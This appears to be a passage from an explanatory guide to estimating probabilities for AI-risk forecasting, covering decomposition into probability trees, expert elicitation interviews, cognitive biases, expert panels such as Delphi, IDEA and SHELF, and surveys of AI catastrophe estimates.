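The funder should split an event when the parts have separate evidence and the whole has none. This is true of its own tree, where node A has measured trends, node B has a record of treaties, and node C is a question for engineers, but nobody has a record of all three happening together. Each stage should also be necessary for the outcome, and somebody should be able to sensibly estimate its probability given the earlier stages.

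By the same rule, the funder should leave node B whole. The count of nuclear treaties already covers opening talks, agreeing on a text, including inspection, and signing, so splitting the agreement into those steps would replace one counted rate with four guesses.

A forecaster can usually also remove a stage that everyone considers nearly certain, but it is worth asking more than one person first. Carlsmith's estimate for premise 6 hardly changes his final probability, but the superforecasters' estimate of 40% cuts theirs by more than half.

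The funder can check the tree by also estimating the probability of the whole event directly. This estimate has to be made before anyone sees the product of the stage probabilities. Good Judgment used a version of this check in its survey, asking the superforecasters whether the product of their figures differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

Suppose the funder directly estimates the joint event at 0.05, but multiplying the stages gives 0.03. To reach 0.05 by changing one node, the funder would have to raise A to 0.83, B to 0.17 or C to 1. It can rule out raising C to 1, since somebody else might well build the tools. Raising A to 0.83 would put it above the 0.77 that the funder got by trusting METR's trend completely. Raising B to 0.17 would keep it within the range that the treaty record allows, so the funder looks at B again. It checks whether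 it estimated 0.10 on the assumption that A has happened, and whether it left out any way of reaching an agreement.

Raising all three nodes by about a fifth would also close the gap, and no argument about a single node can rule that out. If the funder finds no mistake at node B, it has reason to keep 0.03, because it can cite evidence for each part of that figure but not for the 0.05. Either figure would justify the grant. A direct estimate of 0.01 would be more troubling because it falls below break-even, and the funder would have to find the cause of the disagreement before spending anything.

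## Drawing a number from one person's judgement

The funder lowered the probability at node B from the treaty count's 0.125 to 0.10 by argument alone. It can test that step by questioning an adviser who knows US–China diplomacy, such as a former official who took part in talks on technology. If the funder sends only a quick email asking for a number, the reply might depend on the last figure the adviser read, what the adviser hopes will happen, or the scale printed on the form. Decision analysts developed a planned interview to limit these effects, and psychologists have tested many of its parts.

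### The interview

In *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975) described how their group at the Stanford Research Institute questioned experts. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) divides the interview into five stages: motives, definitions, evidence, the number and a check.

The interviewer first explains what the number is for and asks whether the adviser gains or loses by any particular answer. A manager may give a target instead of a forecast, and an expert may feel that other people expect certainty. It helps to say that a probability is not a promise. The funder should also withhold its own estimate of 0.10 and the break-even probability of 0.067 at node B. An adviser who wanted the grant to go ahead and knew the break-even probability could simply give a higher number.

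Next, the adviser reads the resolution criteria for node B and restates them, while the interviewer listens for unstated assumptions. If the adviser has assumed that there will be no war over Taiwan, for example, the probability would be conditional on peace as well as on event A, and too high for the funder's tree. The interviewer would then ask the adviser to allow for the chance of war.

In the third stage, the adviser reviews the evidence, starting with the outside view and then turning to what is particular about this case. The interviewer also asks why the adviser's first inclination might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this with two-choice general-knowledge questions. People who wrote down reasons against their chosen answer were better calibrated afterwards, but writing down reasons in favour made no difference.

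The interviewer asks for the number only after these steps, preferably in more than one way. In the manual's sample session, the interviewer asks about odds, uses a device called a probability wheel, and then asks about intervals. Finally, the interviewer turns the number into bets and asks whether the adviser would accept them. If not, they go back to the evidence.

Stael von Holstein and Matheson drew on years of consulting work and on experiments by Kahneman, Tversky and others about particular errors. This evidence supports the individual parts of the interview better than the interview as a whole. The interviewer also doesn't always have to be in the room. Researchers compared face-to-face interviews with a carefully built online survey and found no significant difference in the answers that could be directly compared.

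### Comparing the event with a wheel

Many people struggle to say whether their confidence is closer to 5% or 15%, but can choose between two bets. A probability wheel is a disc with a spinning pointer and two sectors, one orange and one blue, whose sizes the interviewer can change. The adviser chooses between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if the pointer stops on orange. An adviser who chooses the wheel thinks the event is less likely than the pointer stopping on orange. The interviewer adjusts the sectors until the adviser has no preference, and the orange share of the disc is then the adviser's probability. Since the prize is the same either way, the adviser's attitude to money or risk should not affect the choice.

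For node B, the interviewer asks the adviser to imagine that it is the start of 2030 and event A has been confirmed. Either bet, if won, pays $100 at the start of 2032, so that the adviser does not choose the wheel just to get the money sooner.

| Orange share of the wheel | Adviser's choice | What it implies for node B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wheel | Below 0.50 |
| 2% | Agreement | Above 0.02 |
| 25% | Wheel | Below 0.25 |
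| 5% | Agreement | Above 0.05 |
| 15% | Wheel, after a pause | Below 0.15 |
| 8% | Agreement, after a pause | Above 0.08 |
| 10% | No preference | About 0.10 |

To check the answer, the interviewer asks whether nine to one against sounds right, and the adviser says it does. The interviewer then reverses the bet, offering a choice between $100 if there is no agreement and $100 if a wheel that is 90% orange stops on orange. Again the adviser has no preference. Had the adviser preferred the bet on no agreement, the two answers would have contradicted each other, and the interviewer would have gone back to the evidence.

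The adviser answered quickly at first but paused when the orange share was 15% or 8%, so 0.10 is probably a fair summary of a belief that could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.15. That whole range is above 0.067, so the funder would spend the money at any probability within it.

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes difficulties using this method with doctors who had to supply a large set of probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. The doctors often found the lotteries hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical. Other formats also caused problems. Few people in the Netherlands get this cancer, so the doctors struggled to picture a hundred patients with the same characteristics. When they marked several probabilities on one plain line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat.

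Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so a person's preference between that bet and the wheel would reveal little about the probability they assign to it. The wheel also works poorly for small probabilities. On a disc 30 centimetres across, a 1% sector takes up about 9 millimetres of the rim, and a 0.1% sector takes up less than 1 millimetre. For these probabilities, the interviewer can use a drum of numbered tickets instead.

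### Asking for a range

Some nodes depend on a quantity, such as a date or a cost, and an adviser can give a range for it. Overconfidence in ranges is easy to measure by counting how often the true value falls inside them. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight and found that some sets of ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been.

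People were less overconfident when they gave each end of an 80% range separately than when they gave the whole range at once. For the separate ends, they gave one value that they were 90% sure was too low and another that they were 90% sure was too high, which leaves 80% between them. Soll and Klayman attribute the improvement to people searching their memory for different evidence when they answer each question. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) also got wider ranges by asking one group for only the lower end and another for only the upper end.

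Teigen and Jørgensen also noticed that people did not believe their own ranges. Asked how likely a supposedly 90% range was to contain the answer, some groups said 50% or less. This suggests letting people choose a range first and state their confidence in it afterwards. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) turned the idea into a four-step question:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
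2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that your range contains the true value?

Seventy-nine specialists in public health and ecology tried the four-step question. Once rescaled to 80% confidence, their ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. Two of the three studies compared the question with a three-step version in which people had to give an 80% range. The four-step version reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, which would usually count as a medium-sized effect. The 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the real gain could be negligible or large.

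Rescaling uses a simple formula:

new lower end = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

new upper end = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

For example, the interviewer could ask the adviser how many months after the end of 2029 the two governments would sign, if they ever do. The adviser gives a lowest value of 12, a highest of 48 and a best guess of 24, with 60% confidence in the range. The 80% range is then 8 to 56 months.

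This also gives a rough check on node B, whose deadline is 24 months after the end of 2029. If the adviser's best guess is their median estimate, any agreement has a 0.5 chance of coming too late. An adviser who puts the chance of the governments ever signing at 0.20 should therefore give node B a probability of 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.10.

Many analysts recommend asking for the low and high ends of a range before the best guess, because giving the guess first could make the range too narrow. Researchers tested this in three experiments with 550 Canadian and American adults. The order did not significantly affect how wide the ranges were or how often they contained the correct answer. When rescaled to 80% confidence, the ranges contained it between 62% and 67% of the time. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, by 0.29 standard deviations over the three experiments, but only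 one of nine comparisons was statistically significant.

Asking in this order takes no extra work if the funder wants a range anyway, but adding three questions just to improve a best guess is hardly worth it. The funder could get more from those questions by asking for probabilities that have to add up. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked for four logically related probabilities, and accuracy improved by 0.96 standard deviations when they adjusted the answers to obey the rules of probability.

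Suppose the adviser gives 0.12 to an agreement with inspection, 0.18 to one without, and 0.90 to no agreement, each on a separate page of a form. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The simplest correction is to divide each by 1.2, which gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75. Mandel and colleagues used a test with known answers, so the gain in accuracy may be smaller for an event like this one.

The accuracy of a person's range also depends on the confidence level requested. Budescu and Du (2007) found that people's 90% ranges were too narrow and their 50% ranges too wide, while their 70% ranges were about right. An interviewer who must fix a level in advance should probably choose 70%. A funder who gets an 80% range from an adviser with no track record should probably treat it as having about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value.

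### Anchoring

An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards it, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of people. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

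An interviewer who opens with "Is it more than 30%?" gives the adviser an anchor. The offers in the wheel exercise started far apart and alternated between high and low so that no single figure would anchor the adviser. If the interviewer had started at 50% and reduced the orange share a little at a time, the adviser might have stopped too early, at about 20%.

An adviser who has already seen someone else's estimate may give a number too close to it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low suggestion from its supposed owner. The experts gave higher valuations after the high suggestion than after the low one, but the difference was much smaller when the researcher first asked them for arguments against the suggestion. An adviser who has read that a prominent forecaster gives an agreement a 40% chance should therefore list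 reasons why 40% is wrong before giving a number.

The treaty count is a harder case because it's both an anchor and good evidence. Hiding it would make the adviser's answer more independent but less informed. The interviewer can ask for the adviser's own reference class and a first estimate, then show the treaty count and ask for a second estimate. If the estimate changes, the adviser should be able to say what information the treaties added.

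### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Tversky and Kahneman called availability. In a 1973 experiment, they played people recordings of lists containing 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 out of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

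Imagined events can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the win it had imagined was more likely than the other group did.

Anyone who describes the world at a node before giving a number risks adding details that make the outcome feel more likely. The adviser at node B has to picture the panel's verdict on event A. If the adviser also imagines officials flying to Geneva, the agreement will start to feel likely. The interviewer should describe only the condition.

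Asking the adviser to explain how an alternative outcome could happen also helps. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that people who explained how one outcome might come about thought it more likely, but that the bias shrank when they also explained a plausible alternative. At node B, the adviser could describe how talks might reach a signature by 2031 and how they might collapse, spending about as long on each. The question should mention both outcomes. Williams and Mandel (2007) found that people judged probabilities more accurately when the question mentioned both the event occurring and it not occurring, rather than only the event occurring.

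### Hopes and interests

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, distinguish errors in thinking, such as anchoring and availability, from errors that come from wanting a particular answer. An adviser who has spent years promoting arms control, or who hopes to be paid to work on the inspection tools, may overrate the chance of an agreement because they want one.

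Simply wanting an outcome may bias a person's probability for it less than people suppose. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments and found good evidence of wishful thinking in games of pure chance, such as drawing cards, but little elsewhere. The effect is clearer when people have a side to argue.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of students the same papers from a lawsuit over a road accident, in which the injured person wanted $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge would award. The plaintiffs predicted about $22,000 more on average than the defendants. In other pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses of their own side's case, and the gap was less than $5,000. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who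 made no list.

Something similar may happen in forecasts about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists and superforecasters together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to estimate threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, despite rewards for good arguments. Participants strongly convinced of the risk from AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates, but not for near ones. Karger and colleagues think some participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when nobody would soon prove them wrong.

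That pattern doesn't prove bias. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. People who dismiss the risk can be suspected of bias too, since some of them have careers or investments that depend on AI.

For node B, the funder can use the remedy from the lawsuit experiment and ask the adviser for the three weakest points in the case for his or her known view. It can also ask for the probability before saying which grant depends on it. Neither step will stop an adviser who is determined to mislead, and the best protection against that is to question someone else as well.

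### When 50% means "no idea"

Surveys that ask for probabilities tend to collect too many answers of exactly 50%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin explained in 1999 that some people who write 50% think the event is as likely as not, but others have in mind the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in everyday speech can mean that they have no idea.

The second kind of answer can badly distort a tree. If an adviser with no opinion about node B writes 50%, the joint probability becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, and the expected value of the grant rises from 0.5 units to 6.5. A few such answers can also distort the average of a larger group. If seven advisers say 10% and three say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 22%.

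The answer format affects the probabilities people give. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared a blank box with a line marked from 0% to 100%, with and without a magnifier that enlarged the part of the line people clicked on. Both versions of the line produced fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than the box did, especially from people less comfortable with numbers. The answers also seemed to fit people's health and behaviour slightly better. The line should probably have more than three marks, since the doctors in the cancer project disliked a plain line with only three.

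A simpler remedy in an interview is to ask an adviser who says 50% whether they mean an even chance or have no opinion. If the adviser has no opinion about node B, the funder leaves the answer out and keeps the number from the treaties. By the same test, the funder would keep the 0.5 at node A, because they calculated it from two readings of the trend data.

The ambiguity can return when someone passes the answer on. Mandel and Irwin (2023) gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, as numbers, or as both. People who saw numbers, alone or with words, were less prone to the fifty-fifty confusion and better at telling low probabilities from high ones. This is another reason for the funder to record "10%" rather than "unlikely".

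### Very small probabilities

The methods above work reasonably well for a probability like 0.10. For much smaller probabilities, how the question is asked can affect the answer more than anything the adviser knows. The clearest evidence comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament.

In a survey reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would be extinct by 2100. It then asked people from the same sample to give the probability as "1 in X". The second form also listed about ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

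| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

On the percentage form, the public's 2% for AI fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that he at first wondered whether the tournament had been worth the trouble, since people on the internet gave much the same answers as the specialists. The second form made the agreement look less meaningful.

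There are good reasons to distrust the percentages. People rarely use a percentage below 1, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% without meaning it literally. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Percentages also vary between surveys. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites its own earlier survey of Americans, in which the most common answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1% but the median was about 15%.

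The "1 in X" answers are no more reliable. That form was mostly a list of long odds, which may have anchored people's answers. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that was left. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and taken the number from the form. The second form also changed both the scale and the examples, so the comparison can't show which change made the answers differ.

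Researchers cannot check which way of eliciting extinction forecasts works best by waiting for the outcome, since humanity will go extinct at most once. Karger accepts that they do not yet know how to elicit such forecasts. They can test different question formats on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from bee stings or lightning. When he spoke, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had begun such an experiment. Some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but the team had data from only a few hundred people. Even if the results were clear, a format that helps people estimate deaths from bee stings, which happen every year, might not help with an event that has never happened.

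Specialists and superforecasters may be less easily swayed than the public, because many had already thought about the risks and are used to working with probabilities, but the institute had not tested this when Karger gave the interview. Skill at ordinary forecasting is only limited reassurance, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose outcomes were soon known. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), who include the founders of that research, acknowledge that it is unclear how much its methods improve probabilities for rare events with severe consequences.

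Critics have used the result against surveys about AI in general. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) cites the 750,000-fold gap as proof that the way a question is presented can drastically change people's answers. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel's report, replied in a personal capacity that this was mainly a problem of measuring low probabilities, and that the institute was testing the panel for framing effects. He seems right that a gap that large shouldn't be expected at a node like B. But a change of format could still explain part of the hundredfold difference between the two advisers' estimates of the funder's joint event, 0.001 and 0.10.

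Replacing precise numbers with words or broad categories would be a mistake. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied geopolitical forecasts with Barbara Mellers and others, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers improved accuracy most for very rare events. On a form that offers only steps of 10%, someone who thinks the probability is 2% would have to choose between 0% and 10%.

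One alternative is to ask first for the nearest power of ten, then for a more exact figure. *The Improbability Scale* proposes a measure suited to this, −log10(p), where p is the probability. It is 1 for the agreement at node B, 5.4 for being struck by lightning in a given year and 5.8 for being dealt a royal flush. The public's two medians for extinction from AI would be 1.7 and 7.5. Choosing between 3 and 4 may feel more natural than choosing between 0.1% and 0.01%, but no one has yet tested whether people choose more accurately that way.

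Until a better method exists, a planner who needs an estimate of a very small probability should ask the adviser for it in both formats, with some comparison events more likely than the expected answer and some less likely. The format matters only if the two answers lead to different decisions. In that case, the planner has not yet measured the adviser's belief and shouldn't pick the more convenient figure.

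An interviewer can often avoid asking for a tiny number. The funder's 0.03 was calculated from three probabilities, each large enough for the wheel. Breaking the number down in this way can also test the adviser who put the joint event at 0.001. If that adviser accepts 0.5 at node A and 0.6 at node C, the probability at node B has to be about 1 in 300. The interviewer can offer a choice between $100 if the agreement is signed and $100 if the adviser draws the one winning ticket from a drum of 300. An adviser who prefers the bet on the agreement doesn't believe the 0.001.

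## Running a panel of experts

Interviewing an adviser can show whether they believe their own number, but not whether other well-informed people would agree with it. The funder therefore puts the question at node B to several advisers. It has to decide whom to invite and how much of each other's answers they should hear, and either decision can change the result.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert on frequent events is someone who has seen many of them. Nobody has seen the US and China sign an agreement limiting AI, so organisers look for substitutes such as job titles and publications. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) required experts to have either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

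Such criteria show that people know the subject, but not that they can forecast it. Mark Burgman and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on test questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings predicted the results poorly. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic specialists over about two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they were hardly more accurate on their own subjects than well-informed people from other fields.

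Experts are harder to choose for questions about advanced AI because these questions often span two fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whom to ask. Participants thought that a useful estimate requires knowledge of both AI and the area at risk, and that few people have both. Some suggested using superforecasters instead, but others doubted that generalists could judge highly technical steps.

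No single group is expert on the funder's whole tree. Researchers who test AI systems know most about node A. Former negotiators and historians of arms control know most about node B. A superforecaster or two would also help there, because the question is partly about base rates. Node C needs inspection engineers who don't hope to be paid to build the tools. The funder can run a separate small panel for each node, as long as it tells the node B panel to assume that A has happened.

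The mix of people on a panel can affect its average forecast more than their discussion does. In the conditional trees study, the worried experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 16.8% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. If nobody changed their mind, a panel of eight of these experts and two of the superforecasters would average 13.5%, while a panel of two experts and eight superforecasters would average 3.6%.

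People also choose whether to take part. Suppose a fifth of all specialists are worried about some risk and give it a 20% probability, while the rest give it 2%. The average over the whole profession is 5.6%. If the worried ones are three times as likely to accept the invitation, the average among those who reply is 9.7%. Sending more invitations won't fix this, because the larger sample would be skewed in the same way. It helps to list the views and professions the panel needs before inviting anyone, and then to recruit individually for any that are missing.

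### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

When a panel meets in a room to reach agreement, which is the simplest way to use one, its members influence each other in ways that have little to do with evidence. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several of his assistants had given the same wrong answer aloud. People repeated the wrong answer about 37% of the time, though they almost never made such a mistake alone.

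Groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member had only some of the facts in the best candidate's favour, fewer than a quarter did, even though the members together still had all the information.

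Researchers have designed several procedures to keep the benefits of a group while limiting these effects. The oldest is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. The experts read the same briefing and separately send in estimates with written reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary of the numbers and arguments without names, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat this until the estimates settle or the planned rounds run out.

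Delphi panelists answer anonymously, so a famous professor's estimate counts for no more than anyone else's. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999. Delphi panels were more accurate than the plain average of a similar group's separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they are only a rough guide to how specialists would do on node B.

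Delphi is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that specialists may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. Delphi can also produce agreement without learning, because an expert who sees that most others said 10% can move towards 10% without reading their arguments.

IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", lets the experts talk to each other. Each expert first gives a private estimate, usually with the four-step question from the interview. The facilitator then shows everyone the answers and leads a discussion of why they differ. Finally, each expert gives a second private estimate, which doesn't have to agree with anyone else's, and the organisers combine these.

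Suppose the funder runs IDEA at node B with five advisers.

| Adviser | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the discussion, adviser 5 turns out to have been thinking of any agreement on AI, including one without inspection. Adviser 5's revised estimate accounts for nearly all of the fall in the average, which now matches the 0.10 already in the tree. The other advisers moved only a little. Estimates still range from 0.04 to 0.14, and the remaining disagreement seems to be about what will happen rather than what the question means.

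Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 on 14 upcoming events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and scored their estimates once the outcomes were known. A group's combined estimate was almost always more accurate than its members' individual estimates, and the discussion round improved both. Hemming and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to removing ambiguous wording, as with adviser 5.

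The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley designed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, to produce a single answer, mainly for uncertain quantities such as the date on which the United States and China sign an agreement. The experts study a shared file of evidence. Each then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median, and the two quartiles, which divide the probability on each side of the median in half. A facilitator draws everyone's curves on one chart, and the group discusses them.

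The facilitator asks the experts to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, rather than asking them to compromise. They settle on figures for this observer, the facilitator fits a curve to them, and the group checks what the curve implies, such as the chance that an agreement comes too late for node B. An expert who still holds a different view can accept the curve as a fair summary.

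There is less evidence on SHELF's accuracy. Cameron Williams, Kevin Wilson and Nina Wilson (2021) compared it with two mathematical ways of combining the same experts' judgements for a clinical trial. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but this was a single exercise. SHELF also depends more on the facilitator than the other procedures do, because the group reaches its final figures through open discussion, where a confident speaker can dominate.

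| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Private | Private | Private |
| Exchange | Anonymous written summaries | Open discussion | Open discussion |
| Final estimate | Private, after two or more rounds | Private, after one discussion | One curve agreed by the group |
| Bias it limits best | Deference to status | Misread questions and pressure to agree | Splitting the difference without giving reasons |
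| Main weakness | Slow, and people may drift to the middle | Speakers can still sway others | One person can dominate, and the result hides disagreement |

No experiment has ranked IDEA, SHELF and Delphi on questions like the funder's. IDEA seems the best choice for node B because people could misread the node's complicated wording, and because the funder needs to see how much the advisers still disagree. SHELF is more useful when a model requires a single probability curve for a cost or date, and Delphi is more useful when the experts are numerous, located far from each other or very unequal in rank.

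### Estimating risk from benchmark results

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, has built IDEA into a larger method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want to turn an AI system's score on a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, into an estimate of harm. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios to represent a type of risk.
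2. Break each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI assistance, mostly from past records.
4. Choose benchmarks whose tasks resemble the steps of the scenario.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the yearly damage.

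The fifth step needs the panel. The organisers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each, they ask the experts to imagine an AI system that solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, but usually fails on harder ones. The experts then estimate, for instance, the chance that a criminal group with this system would complete one stage of an attack. They give estimates before and after a discussion in which superforecasters question their reasons.

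Estimates made this way remain usable when a company releases a new model. Once the experts have linked five levels of ability to five probabilities, anyone can look up the new model's score and find the matching probability. The funder could do something similar at node C by asking engineers how likely it is that somebody else has built the inspection tools if AI systems can do a week, a month or six months of research on their own.

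Running a panel takes a lot of work. With 20 quantities, five levels of ability and four answers each, every expert must supply 400 numbers per round. Murray and colleagues report that one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. They save some effort by skipping steps that would succeed more than 85% of the time without AI, since AI could hardly raise those success rates.

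The researchers also ran a small check on their reviewers. Before sending an expert 12 probabilities to review, they falsified three, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that this one reviewer was paying attention, but it only shows that he could spot figures so far off that the researchers already knew they were wrong.

The first full application appears in a companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds for one of its nine scenarios, and language models estimated AI's effect in the other eight. The experts differed far more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. They also differed more about the more capable hypothetical AI systems, which are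 the ones that matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

Some of the method's simplifications make the total too low. It favours scenarios with historical precedents and leaves out routes to harm that the modellers didn't think of. Murray and colleagues also expect it to understate rare, extreme losses, because the experts give ranges for an average and not for the worst cases. The method also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although better odds would probably attract more of them.

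### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a much broader and shallower exercise, asking 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The first round was in September 2025, and two more followed in October and November. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

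Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

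On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. With the extra efforts, five remained above 10%, and all 24 remained above 5%. The table shows four of the five risks they judged most severe overall.

| Risk | Catastrophe if nothing changes | 95% interval for the average | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
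| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into one number, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89%. But some of the risks overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a weapon, for example, belongs in both of the first two rows.

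The word "catastrophic" also covers very different events. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would equal a loss of about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At $200 billion a year, it would cost $1 trillion over five years, and AI would only have to account for a tenth of that to reach the threshold. An expert who added up losses in this way could reasonably give a high probability without expecting anything that most people would call a catastrophe.

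This partly explains why the figures are so much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. The makeup of the panel may also have raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues could count invitations for two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Another channel was a public form on which people nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

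### Whether the five-level scale raised the answers

Another possible cause is the number of levels on the form. Saeri and colleagues did not test whether it affected the answers, so this is an inference from the experiments on partition dependence, the pull towards an equal split. With five levels, an expert who starts from an equal split starts with 20% on a catastrophe.

The earlier formula for this effect shows how large it could be. If w, the weight on the equal split, is again 0.2, the results are:

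| What the expert believes | What the expert reports |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% |

The finding that all 24 risks exceed 5% is therefore the most doubtful, since experts who believed 1% on average would report nearly 5%. The figures near 20% would hardly change. A belief of 1% would become an answer of 10% only if w were almost one half. That seems too high for people who know the subject, so the scale is unlikely to explain most of the 18 estimates above 10%.

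A yes-or-no question would not have been safer, because the equal split between two options is 50%, and the same formula would turn a belief of 1% into 10.8%. A scale with more levels at the harmless end would lower the answers, but that wouldn't make the scale right either. As with any list of branches, measuring how much the form of the question matters would require comparing two versions.

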